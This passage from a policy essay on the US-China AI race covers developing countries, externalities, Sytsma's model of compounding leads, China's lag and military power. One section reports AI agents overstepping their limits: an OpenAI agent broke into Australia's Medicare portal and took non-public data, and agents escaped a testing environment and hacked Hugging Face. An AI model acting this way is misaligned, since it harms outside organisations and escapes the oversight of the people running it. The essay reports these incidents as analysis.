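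### Developing countries and China's offer

Poorer countries tend to worry as much about missing AI's benefits as about its dangers. The September call reflects both concerns, since its signatories want stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI. A country with few doctors and teachers could reasonably suspect that strict rules written by countries that already have AI would mainly keep it from catching up.

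India is both a potential competitor and a dependent user. It is one of the world's largest users of AI but has trouble getting access to the most powerful models, according to The Daily Jagran. In March 2024 its government set aside 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) for a national programme covering compute, data, training and start-ups. That is a large sum for India but very small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. India supports international collaboration on safety but prefers flexible rules that each country can adapt to its needs. It was not among the first signatories of the September call.

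Developing countries can speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first session and the first report from a new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But a vote there gives a country no control over the models that companies in California or Hangzhou train.

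China addresses these countries directly. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) asked how the world could achieve "AI for all" when the divide keeps widening. He rejected a "solo performance by a single country" and proposed "a symphony of international cooperation". He also warned that unequal access could create a "new historical injustice", a phrase that will remind many former colonies that they missed an earlier industrial revolution.

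He also promised that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over the next five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. A new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. The training offer is modest, since about 130 developing countries sharing the places evenly would each get about eight a year. The weather system may matter more, because a reliable storm warning can save lives even where people have no access to frontier AI.

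China has its own reasons for all this. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's usual description of American chip controls. A developing country that supports open access to AI is therefore also supporting China in its dispute with Washington. In DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that popular open-source models give China a rare chance to make the world dependent on its technology. She sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to steer poorer countries towards Chinese chips and software. *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to make its AI products "indispensable" to middle powers.

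The offer still has value for the countries that receive it. Schaefer thinks it is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, because many governments can't afford American frontier models and don't want to take rules from institutions they had no part in building. But she will believe in WAICO's success only when a broader range of countries joins.

An open model also creates less dependence than a subscription. Once a hospital in Kenya has downloaded the model, nobody in Beijing can switch it off, whereas the June order immediately cut off foreign users of Mythos. The hospital still depends on China for the next version, which may not come. As models grow, Chinese companies will need more revenue to pay for training, which gives them a reason to stop releasing models for free. More capable open models are also more dangerous to release. Rebecca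 Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, mentions reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them.

China's respect for other countries' choices probably has limits as well. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points to Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to rely less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though Chinese officials call for cultural diversity in AI.

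One statement in Xi's speech is useful to countries that worry mainly about accidents. He said governments must constantly refine their measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this is his first known reference to that danger in connection with AI. She isn't sure he means the kind of failure that AI safety researchers study, because Chinese officials also use "control" to refer to political control and cybersecurity.

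### Accidents that reached outsiders in 2026

Until 2026, people who warned that a company's AI might harm foreigners relied mostly on hypothetical cases. A real case occurred in Australia early on 19 June, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data but, according to OpenAI, did not reach personal health records.

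The Australian government learned about this very late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an Australian government address meant for tip-offs from the public |
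| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | By about this date the prime minister's office knows |

OpenAI took almost a month to send the email after recording the incident, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

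OpenAI's agents took data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It says its search for further cases costs more than $500,000 a day, and it has changed its policy to notify those affected immediately.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for developers, was another victim. OpenAI said in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked the company. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. Hugging Face is American, so this harm stayed partly inside the leading country, but like the Australian government, the company had no say in OpenAI's test.

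These harms were small compared with the catastrophes that opponents of racing fear. No patient lost private data in the Medicare case, as far as anyone knows, and Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated". The case is better evidence about who bears the burden of such incidents than about whether AI is close to escaping human control. Australian staff had to investigate and repair the damage, their government has set up a task force, and Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That advice may be sensible, but it leaves the potential victims of an American company's tests to pay for their own protection.

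Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The government had already created an Office of AI in July, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised the world's first single national framework for the technology (Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*). But Australia wants American AI companies to invest there, which gives it a reason not to make the rules too strict. In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

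### How much risk the world would accept

The Medicare breach is a small externality, but the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how far a leading country's interests can differ from everyone else's.

Suppose the leading country has 4% of the world's population, roughly the US share. If it develops advanced AI safely, each of its citizens gains an amount g. If development ends in catastrophe, which has probability p, everyone in the world loses an amount c, including the 96% who live elsewhere. The leader's citizens come out ahead on average if (1 − p)g is larger than pc, or equivalently if p is below g/(g + c). If the gain and the loss are equally large, they gain on average by accepting any risk below 50%.

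If we count everyone in the world, and outsiders gain nothing from a safe win, the average gain per person is only 0.04g, while the average loss in a catastrophe is still c. When g equals c, the world as a whole should accept a risk of at most 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%. A government that cared only about its own citizens could therefore be right that taking a 20% risk was in their interest, even though doing so would be terrible for the world.

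The answer changes a lot if the benefits spread. If each outsider gets a share s of what each citizen of the leader gets, the average gain per person worldwide is (0.04 + 0.96s)g. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for three values of s and includes a case in which the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the gain is good.

| What each outsider gets | Leader's citizens, c = g | Whole world, c = g | Leader's citizens, c = 10g | Whole world, c = 10g |
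|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Half as much as a citizen | 50% | 34% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| As much as a citizen | 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

When outsiders share fully in AI's benefits, the leader and the world agree on how much risk to take. So a leader that shares the benefits widely has a better claim to be acting for everyone, although sharing also puts its lead at risk. A leader that rations the benefits can't justify the risks by arguing that all humanity will gain.

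A more populous country's interests differ less from the world's. China has about 17% of the world's population, so if it led and shared nothing, the world's limit in the first case would be about 15% instead of 3.8%. The limit would be higher only because more people would live in the winning country. The calculation assumes that China's citizens would share the gains equally, and it doesn't account for how carefully China would develop AI.

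A safe win might also leave outsiders worse off, for instance if the leader used its power to dictate trade terms. Because there are 24 outsiders for every citizen of the leading country, the world would be worse off if each outsider lost more than about 4% of what each citizen gained, even with no risk of catastrophe.

Most importantly, the calculation treats holding back as safe, ignoring the possibility that a rival might go ahead anyway. An outsider who expects to gain nothing from either country wants the lowest total risk. If a careful American project with a 4% chance of catastrophe replaced a Chinese one with a 10% chance, that outsider should welcome it. If both projects went ahead, the outsider would face a combined risk of nearly 14%. Outsiders should therefore care which country leads, but care more about how many countries are hurrying and how carefully they work.

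The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. That could work for something like the Medicare breach, where a court or regulator could put a price on the damage, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to claim compensation. For those risks, outsiders need rules that apply before the harm happens, which is why the September call strongly emphasizes testing and verification.

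### Who bears the risks inside the leading countries

The calculation also assumed that every citizen of the leading country gains the same amount. If instead a tenth of them receive the whole gain, 10g each, and the rest get nothing, the average is still g. An official working from averages would therefore still accept a risk of up to 50% if c equals g. But the nine-tenths who gain nothing should accept no risk at all, just like outsiders who gain nothing. The other tenth should accept a risk of up to 91% if a gain ten times as large is worth ten times as much to them, though it probably isn't. The people who decide how fast to go, such as executives and large shareholders, are more likely than most to belong to that tenth.

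Taxes and public services could spread the gain, but citizens would have to be able to demand them. A government or company that controlled very powerful AI might depend less on citizens' taxes, work and votes.

Young workers have particular reason to worry about their share. A firm that needs fewer people can usually shrink by not replacing those who leave. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people and 50 of them leave each year. If AI lets it manage with 20 fewer staff, it can hire 30 people instead of 50 and dismiss nobody. Employment at the firm falls by only 2%, but the number of openings falls by 40%. If the firm normally fills those openings with recent graduates, almost all of the reduction falls on them.

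This is why the small average effects on employment that executives have reported so far aren't very reassuring. The average could be small even if people looking for a first job were seriously harmed. A fall in hiring could also have other causes, such as high interest rates, so researchers would have to compare young people in jobs that AI can do with young people in jobs it can't. If AI mainly replaced beginners, firms might later lack experienced staff because they hadn't trained any.

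Older workers also have more savings and property. Amadori and colleagues note that even the people in their replacement group who foresee the most automation expect humans to remain in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. A 60-year-old with a pension fund already owns some capital, unlike a 22-year-old with student debt.

People who haven't been born yet can't vote or buy shares. They would benefit from safe AI as much as anyone, but someone born in 2100 would care little whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040. If a catastrophe ended humanity before then, that person would never be born. Considering future people therefore gives a strong reason to take more time developing advanced AI, but almost no reason to give it up permanently.

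### Benefits that spread, and the cost of delay

Defenders of fast progress can answer that countries outside the contest already benefit from AI, even those that paid nothing to develop it. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told APEC leaders in November that AI was having a "material impact" on global growth and helping to offset the energy shocks from war in the Middle East, according to Head Topics' *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. Safety improvements can also spread across borders. When Firefox's developers used Mythos to repair their browser, they made it safer for users in Nairobi as well as New York.

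Georgieva's remark doesn't show how evenly the benefits spread. World growth could rise because Taiwan and South Korea sold more chips and American companies built more data centres, with little reaching anybody else. Estimating s, the outsiders' share in the calculation, would require evidence from countries that neither build AI nor supply its parts. The Firefox example is more encouraging, since Mozilla gives the browser away, but companies will charge for most of what they make with AI.

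The other reply is that delay also harms people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, many of them in poor countries where people now die of treatable diseases. It isn't obvious that the governments of rich countries are entitled to ask those people to wait.

Six million people is roughly 0.07% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, it would on average save more of the people alive today than it killed. That reduction is small compared with the risks that many AI researchers and executives say they believe in. But anyone who thinks the danger is close to zero, or that waiting wouldn't reduce it, should conclude that delay kills people for no benefit.

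The people who would suffer from a delay are also different from those it would protect most. A patient who will die within a year without a new treatment has much to gain from speed and little to lose from a catastrophe, while a healthy child could lose seventy years of life in one. No speed of development is best for both the patient and the child, and averages over the whole population hide this conflict.

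Governments can ease the conflict because they can slow frontier development without slowing the use of existing AI. A country can install a storm-warning system or a tool that helps nurses read X-rays while companies spend longer testing their next model. Many of the people who would suffer most from a delay at the frontier have not yet benefited from models that are several years old.

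## Does an early lead grow or fade?

A lead is worth much more if it lasts. Rivals shrink it by copying the leader, but the leader can use its better AI and higher income to pull further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built the RAND model mentioned earlier to find out when a lead grows despite this copying.

### Sytsma's model

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

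- technology, or how good each bloc's AI and production methods are
- deployment, or how much work AI does across the economy
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI
- capital, meaning all other buildings and equipment

The income gap depends directly on technology, deployment and capital. Hardware affects it indirectly, by limiting deployment. In this model, AI can do any job a person can, so a bloc can raise its output by running more AI without finding more workers.

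Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 1.39 means four times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio.

If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over, two equations decide what happens:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

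Here β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much deployment increases as its AI improves. The fading rates, λx and λz, are negative when the follower catches up. On its own, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years.

If both fading rates are negative, the gaps grow when β × ρ is larger than λx × λz. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.3, λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.36. A technology gap of 1 would then support a deployment gap of 0.3/0.36, or about 0.83. Learning from that extra deployment would add 0.25 a year to the technology gap, while copying would remove 0.15. The lead would therefore grow, which fits the condition because β × ρ (0.09) is larger than λx × λz (0.054).

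The gap grows slowly, though. Its logarithm doubles about every 11 years, so a leader that was 20% ahead would be 44% ahead after 11 years and about twice as far along as the follower after 22. If the follower copied technology twice as fast (λx = −0.30), the product of the fading rates would be 0.108 and the gap would close, but also slowly, with its logarithm halving about every 24 years.

A shortage of hardware changes the result because a bloc learns only from AI it can run, so the leader has to turn its extra income into chips and data centres. If investment elsewhere in the economy responds quickly, the lead grows when β × μ is larger than λx × (λh + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware and λh is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. With β still at 0.3, λx still at −0.15 and λh at −0.20, the lead grows only if μ is above about 0.067, which on Sytsma's scale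 means putting nearly 7% of national income into AI infrastructure every year. By comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was running at about 0.4% of world output.

Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the income gap. It doesn't stop a technology gap that is already growing.

The last possibility is that λx is positive, which is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Better AI then helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, so the gap grows even if learning from deployment adds nothing.

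### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment in ordinary capital was either fast or slow. Each run covered 20 years. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

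| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, the leader reached a 100-fold advantage in just over half of the runs. The model's conditions for catching up held in another 20% to 24%, whatever the head start. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, because he defines them by the direction of the gap rather than its size, though few governments would call a 30% income gap decisive.

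The result depends heavily on the ranges he chose, which favour a growing lead. He drew β and ρ uniformly from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow the ranges. The strongest fading he allowed was λx = −0.30 and λz = −0.36, whose product is 0.108, and the product of β and ρ exceeds that in about 65% of random draws. With plentiful hardware, the lead would therefore usually grow even if the follower copied at the fastest rate he allowed.

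The range for λx matters even more. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws, which should be about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, assume self-reinforcing AI. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 100-fold gaps, so nearly four in five of them reached that gap. Of the 1,500 or so runs without self-reinforcing AI, only 82 did, or about 5%. For someone who accepts the rest of the model but doubts that AI can improve itself faster than rivals copy it, the chance of a 100-fold gap is therefore about one in twenty, not just over half.

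In 80 of those 82 runs, the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two reached that outcome through learning from deployment alone, because a leader that deploys AI very widely soon runs short of chips.

Sytsma's reason for going as high as 0.50 is also weak. He starts with an estimate that improvements in AI software currently have the same effect as doubling compute every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter to the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed after rivals copied its advances. The last figure is a guess about the point in dispute. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

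The calculation also doesn't match the model, because it works out how much the gap widens in a year, while the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Other simplifications could push the result either way. In the model, the follower closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the lead might level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. He also leaves out trade in goods and assumes that nobody loses control of the AI. He presents the model as a way to find the conditions under which leads grow, and doesn't offer its percentages as forecasts.

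He then tested two policies, each at three strengths, that a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. With "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and hardware build-up. With "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

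| Follower's policy | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting before the gap reached five-fold helped. Even with self-reinforcing AI, strong denial that started early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. This conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing AI better than the other runs. In those other runs, going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate, and strong denial worked nearly as well when it started somewhat later.

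The policies perform poorly against self-reinforcing AI partly because he assumed their effects are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can't make the lead fade if λx starts at 0.3.

China is the follower in today's contest, so these results are about Chinese measures against the United States. Sytsma didn't simulate the opposite case, in which a leader holds back a follower, as with American chip controls. The earlier example suggests that if these controls cut the follower's rate of copying from −0.30 to −0.15, a lead that would have faded would grow instead.

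### Dominance without a sudden jump

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Sytsma cites, argued in 2019 that one country or company could come to dominate even without a sudden jump in AI progress. He imagined an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast as the original. He thought that in the period since the original, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, because new kinds of warship and aircraft made fleets of older ones useless. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

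He later withdrew part of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader knows 100 useful things its rival doesn't, and each side discovers 100 a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If both sides speed up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secrets, which is hard if most of its progress comes from public research that its rival can also read.

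Kokotajlo still thought dominance was more likely than in the past, because leaks and spying probably wouldn't speed up as much as research, and a single company might do a large part of the important work. But his correction means that faster progress alone doesn't make a lead of a given length decisive, since the leader also has to keep the lead from getting shorter.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argues that if AI and robots could do all the work, larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. At present a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With full automation it could, and the new workers would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

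In his simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k sets the pace. If k is 0.001, two isolated economies of size 60 and 40 at first grow at 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years their sizes are 150 and 67, and after 15 years they are 600 and 100. The larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one to 6 times, without ever having better technology. The formula can't hold for long, since it makes the larger economy infinite before year 17, but real growth could follow it for a while before reaching physical limits.

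The result in this example depends heavily on countries being isolated from each other. If they trade, the output of the whole trading bloc matters, so a country with a quarter of world output would lose to the other three-quarters trading among themselves. Davidson therefore thinks the leader would need more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States alone has about a quarter, though he thinks AI could take it past half. Even with more than half, a leader would find it expensive to leave the world market, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a sharp fall in output if rapid growth would soon make up for it, or might threaten to leave to get better terms of trade.

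Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. In his view, the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to exclude authoritarian countries.

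A leader that managed this might make its advantage permanent by taking resources nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest first could keep its position even after others had copied its technology. This argument is much more speculative than the one about growth, and Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the energy.

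Davidson's argument requires growth to accelerate in a way he acknowledges most economists don't expect, though it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. It also describes competition between whole economies, while Kokotajlo was thinking mainly about a company that kept its ideas secret. Both still face the same obstacle, as does Sytsma, whose results depend mostly on whether λx, the net effect of self-improvement and copying, is above or below zero.

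### How far China trails

The most useful measure of copying so far is how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Several estimates from the second half of 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and the research group Epoch AI found the same lag between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates may share some test data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

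Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Many of the best are Chinese, though Anthropic says China's leading companies have begun to keep their strongest models to themselves.

Comparisons of test scores are more confusing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But on another index in late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 28% lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (47 against 65), according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

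These percentages measure different things. On an easy test, two models might score 97 and 94, a gap of 3%, even though the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. The index in the November comparison had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as tests of how often a model makes things up. The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one, so it looks smaller in a comparison made in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, than in one made after Fable 5.2 came out.

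Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind. Yet people keep announcing that China is catching up, and she thinks many Americans overreact to selected evidence because they already fear losing. If the lag has stayed at about six months, China is advancing as fast as the frontier, which is impressive, but it isn't overtaking the US.

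For many users, the Chinese models' lag hardly matters. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, but OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35. Building a shop website is too easy a test to show how the models would compare at designing chips or breaking into networks.

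### Chips, money and copying

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites a study's estimate of an 11-fold advantage if Washington tightens its controls. Both figures are large, but they must measure different things, because tighter controls shouldn't shrink the advantage.

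Such an advantage gives a lead of only about six months, partly because each further improvement in AI takes several times as much compute as the last. If frontier companies used four times as much compute every year, for example, a rival with a sixteenth of their compute would be two years behind, other things being equal.

Chinese companies shorten their lag by learning from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its actual lag. Besides distillation, Chinese companies can adopt efficiency methods that American ones have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply, read research blogs, and benefit from theft or gossip. Most of these would remain possible even if a government blocked distillation completely.

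Because the American controls cover chipmaking machines as well as the best chips, China can't easily make up its shortage at home. Its manufacturers lack ASML's most advanced machines, and they have trouble making enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Opponents often warn that the controls will push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and is still far behind.

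Events in the autumn of 2026 partly test whether an early lead grows or fades. Washington tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, while American companies made their models harder to distil. Some of those data centres now have spare capacity, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

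If that projection proves right, it would be good evidence that the controls work, though the two changes came so close together that it would be hard to tell which mattered more. Chinese companies are also adapting. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, which will slow it down at first but could make later American restrictions less effective.

The financial gap between American and Chinese AI companies is consistent with Sytsma's reinvestment loop. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the American companies have far more to spend on chips, which help them build better models and attract more customers. Cheap Chinese models weaken the loop by taking some of those customers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that sells automated business services, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving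 most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also use Chinese models, according to El Financiero.

If many firms did the same, the leader's income would grow more slowly than one would expect from its technical lead. But those firms run the Chinese models on their own computers, so MiniMax and its competitors may earn little from them.

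### Whether faster progress speeds up copying

AI systems that do AI research are the most likely reason for a lead to start growing quickly. Anthropic claims that a compute lead will compound as models take over the research, but it gives no measurements to support this. If AI-led research were already widening the American lead, Chinese models should be falling further behind with each release. The estimates for 2026 don't clearly show that, and Tom's Hardware cites chip rules and defences against distillation as the reasons the gap may have grown to nine months.

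As the earlier table of leads showed, when progress speeds up, the technology gap can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If research sped up threefold, China would have to cut a six-month lag to two months to keep the gap in Sytsma's model the same size. Whether the gap grows therefore depends largely on whether copying speeds up as much as research does.

AI would probably make some kinds of copying easier. A Chinese company could use its own AI to work out how an American model was trained, repeat the experiments and write the code. Just knowing that something is possible often helps. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to think. If a company sells access to a better model every month, its rivals can also learn from each new one.

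Other kinds might slow down. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because few if any people would know the important secrets and a human spy couldn't get a job among automated researchers. The reader also expects the side with better AI to be better at stopping hackers. This is plausible for research ideas, but a thief who copied a model's weights would get much of the benefit without knowing how it was trained. Extra intelligence also can't replace missing chips, and a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can run only a fraction as many automated researchers.

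Whether an early lead grows or fades depends heavily on what the leader releases. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. An American company could go further and use its best models only for its own research. Its rivals would then have nothing to distil just as the company's research was speeding up, and Sytsma's λx would be more likely to turn positive.

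A company that did this would give up the sales that pay for its chips and learn less from customers. Competitors at home could sell slightly weaker models and take its market, as Davidson expects American companies to do abroad. A company that can raise money from investors or the government is best able to keep its models private for long. The gap between the models American companies use internally and the ones they sell is therefore worth watching alongside China's lag. If that gap grows from weeks to many months, comparing public models will understate the American lead.

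## Does a lead in AI become military dominance?

A country could stay years ahead in AI and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to do anything important. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* that building AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a country would still have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military strength. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published the paper in August 2026.

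According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It could speed up growth and production, give a country more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape its owner's control, and have wider political effects. The leading country could lose power through some of these as well as gain it. If its army and power grid ran on a system it could no longer control, it would probably suffer first. Mass unemployment could also weaken its government at home just as its armed forces grew stronger.

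Faster growth and more influence could make the leader rich and admired while everyone else stayed independent. The fear that the leader would subjugate even the runner-up is mostly a fear of military force.

### From better models to usable force

Of the military uses of AI, hacking probably requires the least besides intelligence. Even so, attackers need a way into the network and precise knowledge of the equipment connected to it. They also need forces ready to exploit the damage, because the defender will usually restore its systems.

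James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, suggests in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that war might become slightly less likely if both sides are good at hacking. No commander could be sure that their own systems were free of intruders, so complicated operations would be riskier. A one-sided advantage would be much more dangerous. A country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its rival's communications would have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time, though Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

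Weapons designed by Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would still have to wait for testing and production, like other new weapons. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm wouldn't settle disputes within the army and the arms industry, where people have different goals and don't share everything they know. Good use of drones has helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russian advances, but neither country has gained anything like dominance.

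The 2026 war with Iran showed how much production matters. It heavily depleted American munitions, including more than half of the stock of high-end missile interceptors, according to CNAS. Better guidance software doesn't help a military that has run out of missiles. Fearon suspects that AI's most important military effect may be to make some country's arms industry far more efficient, which would depend more on that country's government and society than on its AI models. This is close to Ding's argument about diffusion, applied to weapons.

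AI could also help commanders by sorting sensor data and proposing plans faster than a human staff. But some information doesn't exist until somebody creates it. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two routes of attack, no system can predict the result before the order goes out. To benefit from AI's speed, commanders may also have to let it act before anyone checks its advice.

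Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground while the other side's sensors and missiles improve. He allows for exceptions. For example, if China had much better targeting than the United States, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal to countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital.

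Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers "wonder weapons" such as a fully disarming cyberattack. These would give their owner a significant advantage in war, but several limits on turning military strength into political results would remain.

### What a nuclear-armed follower can still do

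Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear weapons can skip that step. If some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, it has a "secure second strike", and invading it is extremely dangerous however strong the invader is.

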